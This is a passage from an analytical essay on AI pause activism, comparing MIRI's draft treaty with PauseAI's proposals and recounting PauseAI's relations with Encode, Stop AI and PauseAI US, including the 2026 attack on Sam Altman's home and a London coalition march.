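PauseAI's plan relies on many of the same tools. In June 2025, five months before MIRI's paper, Meindertsma and seven co-authors proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025). It is meant to prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. PauseAI has also published several versions of a broader treaty proposal. The comparison below uses the February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025).

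| | MIRI's draft treaty | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Training of general models above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹² parameters, or with an expected score above 86% on the MMLU benchmark, unless developers can guarantee safety |
| Who is in charge | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto, which can admit other members | An international AI safety agency, under a treaty that no single country can block |
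| How to enforce it | Inspections, chip tracking, export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects | Inspections, chip tracking, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, with no stated penalties |
| What would end it | Possible conditions include years of success in alignment research, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project | Knowledge of how to build the systems safely, and democratic control over them |

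MIRI's limit on computation is ten times lower than PauseAI's, but PauseAI's proposal could be stricter in practice because it also limits ability. A developer with an efficient algorithm might use well under 10²⁴ operations and still expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly. They chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and PauseAI's proposal doesn't solve that problem.

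The bigger disagreement is about who holds power. MIRI would give two governments control because no treaty can work without them. PauseAI agrees that both governments are crucial, but wants all countries on board and no single country able to veto the treaty. It also wants to finish faster than the years that treaties normally take, and winning every country's support that quickly would be very hard. A later version of the proposal, from PauseAI (2026), would let a large enough coalition of countries veto both the release of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and the values its makers had given it. MIRI's arrangement looks easier to negotiate, but PauseAI's would give smaller countries more reason to trust the outcome.

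PauseAI treats limits on research, mainly restrictions on publishing more efficient algorithms, as a long-term policy to consider. If the estimate of threefold yearly progress is even roughly right, MIRI has the better argument on this point, because a pause that did not limit research would weaken every year unless the agency kept tightening it.

### The word "temporary"

In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement and told supporters that its position had not changed. It explained that some people felt the word implied that researchers would soon learn to build powerful AI safely, which PauseAI did not want to suggest. It offered to remove the names of earlier signatories who wished to withdraw.

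PauseAI's older documents support this. Its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called for a pause without describing it as temporary, and added that if alignment proved unsolvable, nobody should ever be allowed to train such systems. The word "temporary" appeared in the heading of the February 2025 version, but the warning stayed. So the change brought PauseAI's language closer to MIRI's, but the condition for resuming had been open-ended all along.

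MIRI does not want a permanent ban either, and has said that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic. The remaining difference is how long each expects to wait. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt alignment at all at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. PauseAI takes no position on how hard alignment is, so people can sign its statement whether they expect a solution in five years or fifty.

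### Treaty drafters and organisers

PauseAI promoted the book heavily. It told supporters that the coming weeks might be the biggest moment for awareness of extinction risk since FLI's letter, and announced events in several countries. These included an "unofficial" launch party with ControlAI in London on 22 September.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it would not invest in grassroots advocacy or protests because such work did not play to its strengths, but that it was encouraged by other groups' progress. Some of its staff attend protests as individuals. In 2026 an employee who had worked on the book went to PauseAI US's conference in Washington in a personal capacity and joined the group's organising director in a meeting at a congressional office.

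Da Rui and Fournes, who count MIRI among Moyer's reformers, argue that a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework and the ability to exploit a sudden opportunity. They want policy organisations and experts to provide the framework and the elite agreement, while PauseAI works on the rest. MIRI's draft treaty fits this plan, and its offer to support other people's outreach suits PauseAI, which needs material for its volunteers.

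The two groups differ on what makes a politician act. MIRI wrote in 2024 that policymakers would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians also need pressure from voters, as in their example of the imaginary MEP. MIRI could reply that a politician who more or less accepts that AI is dangerous, or signs ControlAI's mild statement, has not really understood the danger. MIRI also aims to reach the general public, reasoning that elected politicians want to please their constituents. It agrees with PauseAI that public pressure is valuable, but leaves most of the organising to others.

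MIRI is also firmer in its demands than PauseAI. It believes that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent catastrophe, and worries that ordinary politics will reduce its proposals to useless compromises. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. This flexibility makes PauseAI an easier partner for groups with more modest aims. It could also lead to a dispute with MIRI if governments offered a weaker agreement that PauseAI considered worth accepting.

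### How openly to speak of extinction

MIRI has made bluntness part of its strategy. It complains that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give a weaker message in public. When well-meaning advisers told its communications manager to be more diplomatic, MIRI declined, accepting that some people might stop inviting it.

PauseAI also promises in its statement of values not to sugarcoat its message. But another of its values, "diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", means that anyone who wants a pause is equally welcome, whether they worry about cybersecurity, democracy or extinction. A speaker at a PauseAI event could therefore talk honestly about cyberattacks alone and never mention the danger that the movement's leaders care about most.

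This broad approach should help PauseAI grow, but it has a drawback if newcomers never hear the main argument. Someone who joined because of cyberattacks might want to end the pause once companies had dealt with that threat. Da Rui and Fournes say they want the movement to stay focused on catastrophic risk, and the federation gives its chapters approved training material and messaging guidelines.

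MIRI also welcomes people who want a halt for other reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty would help with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and instability between states, and that people might support it without worrying about misalignment. MIRI insists on candour mainly from its own staff, who it believes should say plainly that they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whatever their allies' reasons for supporting the treaty.

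## Encode, Stop AI and the break with PauseAI US

Encode asks for much less than MIRI does. Sneha Revanur founded it as a student group in 2020, and it now campaigns for specific American AI laws. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill Encode co-sponsored, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode also backed New York's RAISE Act, a law with similar aims that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

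None of these measures would stop a company from training a more powerful model, so they fall far short of a pause, but they don't conflict with one. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its impact will probably come from making more moderate safety measures possible, by widening the range of ideas that politicians can discuss. If that is right, Encode benefits when PauseAI US demands more than it does. California's two bills are a poor test of the theory, because SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 and drew on a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice.

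Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US sponsored the California bills, and there is little public record of either one working with Encode or quarrelling with it. In 2025 all three had reason to oppose a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Encode campaigned against the proposal, as did state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. So large a margin makes it hard to credit any one group, and the two PauseAI organisations' role is poorly documented.

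### Stop AI and illegal protest

PauseAI US's quarrel with Stop AI is much better documented. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had both been active in PauseAI US and wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since. According to Transformer, PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, which is consistent with that statement if the protest came before the split.

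Stop AI argues in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that blocking OpenAI's doors shows worried members of the public that they can act. Answering a poll takes little commitment, and Stop AI did not expect most Americans to feel strongly yet. Arrests would not suit PauseAI, which wants politicians to see ordinary voters at its protests.

Stop AI was also hostile to people PauseAI hoped to win over. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called an Anthropic trustee a murderer. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and its donors fund much of AI safety. Two months later a protester shouted at an event with Bengio.

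That November, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI warned the police and the AI companies that Kirchner might be dangerous, and OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

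Stop AI has continued to protest at the companies' offices, and its members have continued to face legal consequences. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* described Wynd Kaufmyn, who had locked OpenAI's doors, as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Whether she was the first depends on whether Reichstadter's case counts, since he spent time in a San Francisco jail in December 2025, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

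### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

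Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such violence morally wrong and contrary to the organisation's aims. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke, and spent part of the trip answering questions about the suspect. She pointed out that the server belonged to the international organisation and was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

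Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, blamed their rhetoric. She told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such groups merely for existing, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

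Thirty-four messages on an open server are weak evidence that PauseAI influenced him. Weiss-Blatt's more general worry is harder to dismiss, because a movement that tells thousands of people they may soon die can't know how each of them will react. But people who believe the danger is that great can hardly keep quiet about it. Sizemore's argument is a good reason to offer frightened people lawful work.

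The attack made PauseAI's associations riskier. Two months later da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI would not ally with anyone it expected to foster violence or use tactics that would undermine PauseAI's long-term aims. They were wary of the "inflammatory and occasionally violence-infused ethos" of anti-AI activism and feared that PauseAI would lose credibility if people took it for a group of rebels.

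### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI once described PauseAI US as one of the national organisations in the network it coordinated, and a volunteer who led PauseAI's software team said the two worked closely together. By June 2026, da Rui and Fournes were stressing that PauseAI US had different leaders and a different approach.

Much of the difference was about people who work at AI companies. Elmore wrote that "it's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them", and that it is also wrong to have friends with a stake in "disempowering or destroying humanity". She argued that humanity faces an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. In her view, an angry confrontation might start to change someone's mind, and public condemnation also brings in donors and volunteers. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicted that effective altruism, if it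 survived, would split into camps for and against the AI industry.

She has also called for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. In her scenario, a disaster has shown everyone that the danger was real, and the defendants plead that building superintelligence was legal. She answered that the Nazi leaders had tried the same defence.

Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, criticised Elmore in the comments under da Rui and Fournes's appeal. He wrote that she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said she had also attacked the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell and staff at ARI, an organisation that lobbies Congress for AI safety. Kasten said he had asked both PauseAI organisations several times to object, and that both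 had refused.

Kasten did not think it was enough for PauseAI to point out that PauseAI US was a separate organisation. The names are so similar that the public will credit or blame each for what the other does. He said he would give nothing to PauseAI while it shared a name with Elmore's organisation and was not more open about how closely the two had been linked. Da Rui promised a fuller account of their shared history.

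A PauseAI US employee replied that the group's top priority was to get volunteers across the country to meet congressional staff. He also agreed with Elmore that working for an AI company is wrong, even in sales or design. Another reader accused him of dodging Kasten's complaint, which was about personal attacks. But a third spent some time reading Elmore's posts, liked many of them, and began to consider donating to PauseAI US. This reader thought it was useful for someone to confront AI safety researchers with the possibility that they are complicit in something evil.

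In early September 2026 Fournes wrote to supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US. Fournes explained that PauseAI points out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Fournes also gave a strategic reason: PauseAI believed that the AI safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause, and wanted to make it easy for people to do so. Fournes added that PauseAI looked forward to working with supporters in the United States, but the statement left American volunteers unsure whom to work with.

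Yudkowsky supported the separation. When a reader dismissed it as petty infighting, he replied that PauseAI had legitimate reasons. He said that in its position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably rename his own organisation to do so. He added that he was not endorsing every argument in the statement.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, rejected the argument that criticizing someone's character is a kind of violence. He called it absurd because people need to judge one another's character to cooperate ethically. Several others agreed with him, including some who disliked Elmore's methods. One of them thought the real problem was that she had misjudged Kasten, and that PauseAI should ask for accurate judgments of character rather than forbid all such judgments.

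Ngo is right about the principle, and PauseAI has trouble keeping to its own rule. In June, da Rui and Fournes had themselves written that some companies and governments were "just reckless" and prepared to gamble everyone's lives, which is a claim about character as much as conduct. One commenter suggested a better rule, that organisations should describe what people have done and leave individuals to judge their character. Elmore had made it difficult to separate her own judgments from PauseAI US's by declaring that her tweets represented the organisation's worldview.

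PauseAI's practical case is much stronger. One reader had put off joining PauseAI UK, assuming it endorsed Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what the American group did. PauseAI also hopes that company researchers will speak in favour of a pause, and those researchers are less likely to help people who want to put them on trial.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, defended the idea of trials. He argued that societies use trials instead of violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might already cover the companies' conduct. His proposal is more moderate than Elmore's, since she had dismissed the defence that the work was legal. Other commenters replied that the Nuremberg court had convicted people of crimes defined after the fact and had sentenced some to death. They thought it wiser to leave opponents a way out.

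Elmore's tactics might still help the wider movement. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, thinks she sometimes judges people without enough argument, but that her example makes it easier for him and others to criticise AI developers. One commenter said researchers on social movements broadly agree that a radical group can make moderate ones look more reasonable, though the commenter did not think highly of the research. Another doubted that harsh moral condemnation had worked in the animal rights movement, where Elmore used to campaign. Even if radicals do make moderates look more reasonable, the effect is probably stronger when people can tell the two apart, which is difficult when both call themselves PauseAI.

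Some readers suspected that money was behind the break. One claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor to AI safety, had barred grants for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, including jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. This reader, who gave no source, said the fund had told PauseAI that it was ineligible for that reason. It is unclear whether the fund has since changed its policy.

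PauseAI needed donors, but if the fund did bar all advocacy, disowning Elmore would not have made PauseAI eligible. The break could still reassure other donors who disliked the association. PauseAI has kept its name, so it has not met Kasten's condition. One commenter proposed that a funder pay Elmore to give up the PauseAI name and start a more combative group under a different name.

### Marching with other causes

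While PauseAI was moving away from PauseAI US, it was working with groups whose concerns differed much more from its own. On 28 February 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had started that campaign a few months earlier. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. PauseAI described the march as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups.

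About 300 people were at the march at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put attendance in the thousands, which is almost certainly wrong. Even the lowest of these figures is well above the few dozen people who attended PauseAI's London protest the previous summer.

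The coalition's demands included binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). PauseAI also wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say they would support a pause in principle, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already had, according to PauseAI (2026).

Many marchers had come for other reasons. Illustrators objected to companies training AI on their work, and others worried about data centres' use of water. One speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple, talked mostly about corporate power. Outside DeepMind's office, Fournes presented this mix as a strength, telling the crowd that people with very different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down.

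An attendee who expects superintelligence to kill everyone was less pleased. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), he described most of the speeches as generic left-wing complaints about big technology companies, which he did not want to support. He liked Fournes's speech and still thought well of PauseAI, but said he would probably avoid another march held jointly with a group he disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was for the general public, journalists and politicians, and that people worried about losing control of their lives to AI could come to worry about extinction too.

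Da Rui and Fournes later cited the assembly that followed the march as evidence that this happens. They wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Another attendee flatly denied this. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, then one person from each table read out a summary. Extinction came up because some of them already believed in the risk when they arrived. The organisers had agreed before the march to ask for a pause.

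*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* supports the denial. At its author's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Everybody at another table could agree on only one demand, a way to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary mentioned extinction first, in a long list. Da Rui and Fournes may have heard conversations that the other two missed, but the assembly as a whole does not seem to have converged on anything.

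The attendee who denied the claim also complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak about it, so the message probably varied between speeches. A director of PauseAI Australia said there was a real risk that the movement could become simply anti-AI. He estimated that about half of the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other grievances, and said the chapter always steers its talks with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

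PauseAI's later protests focused more on extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The 21 November rally was about three times the size of the February march.
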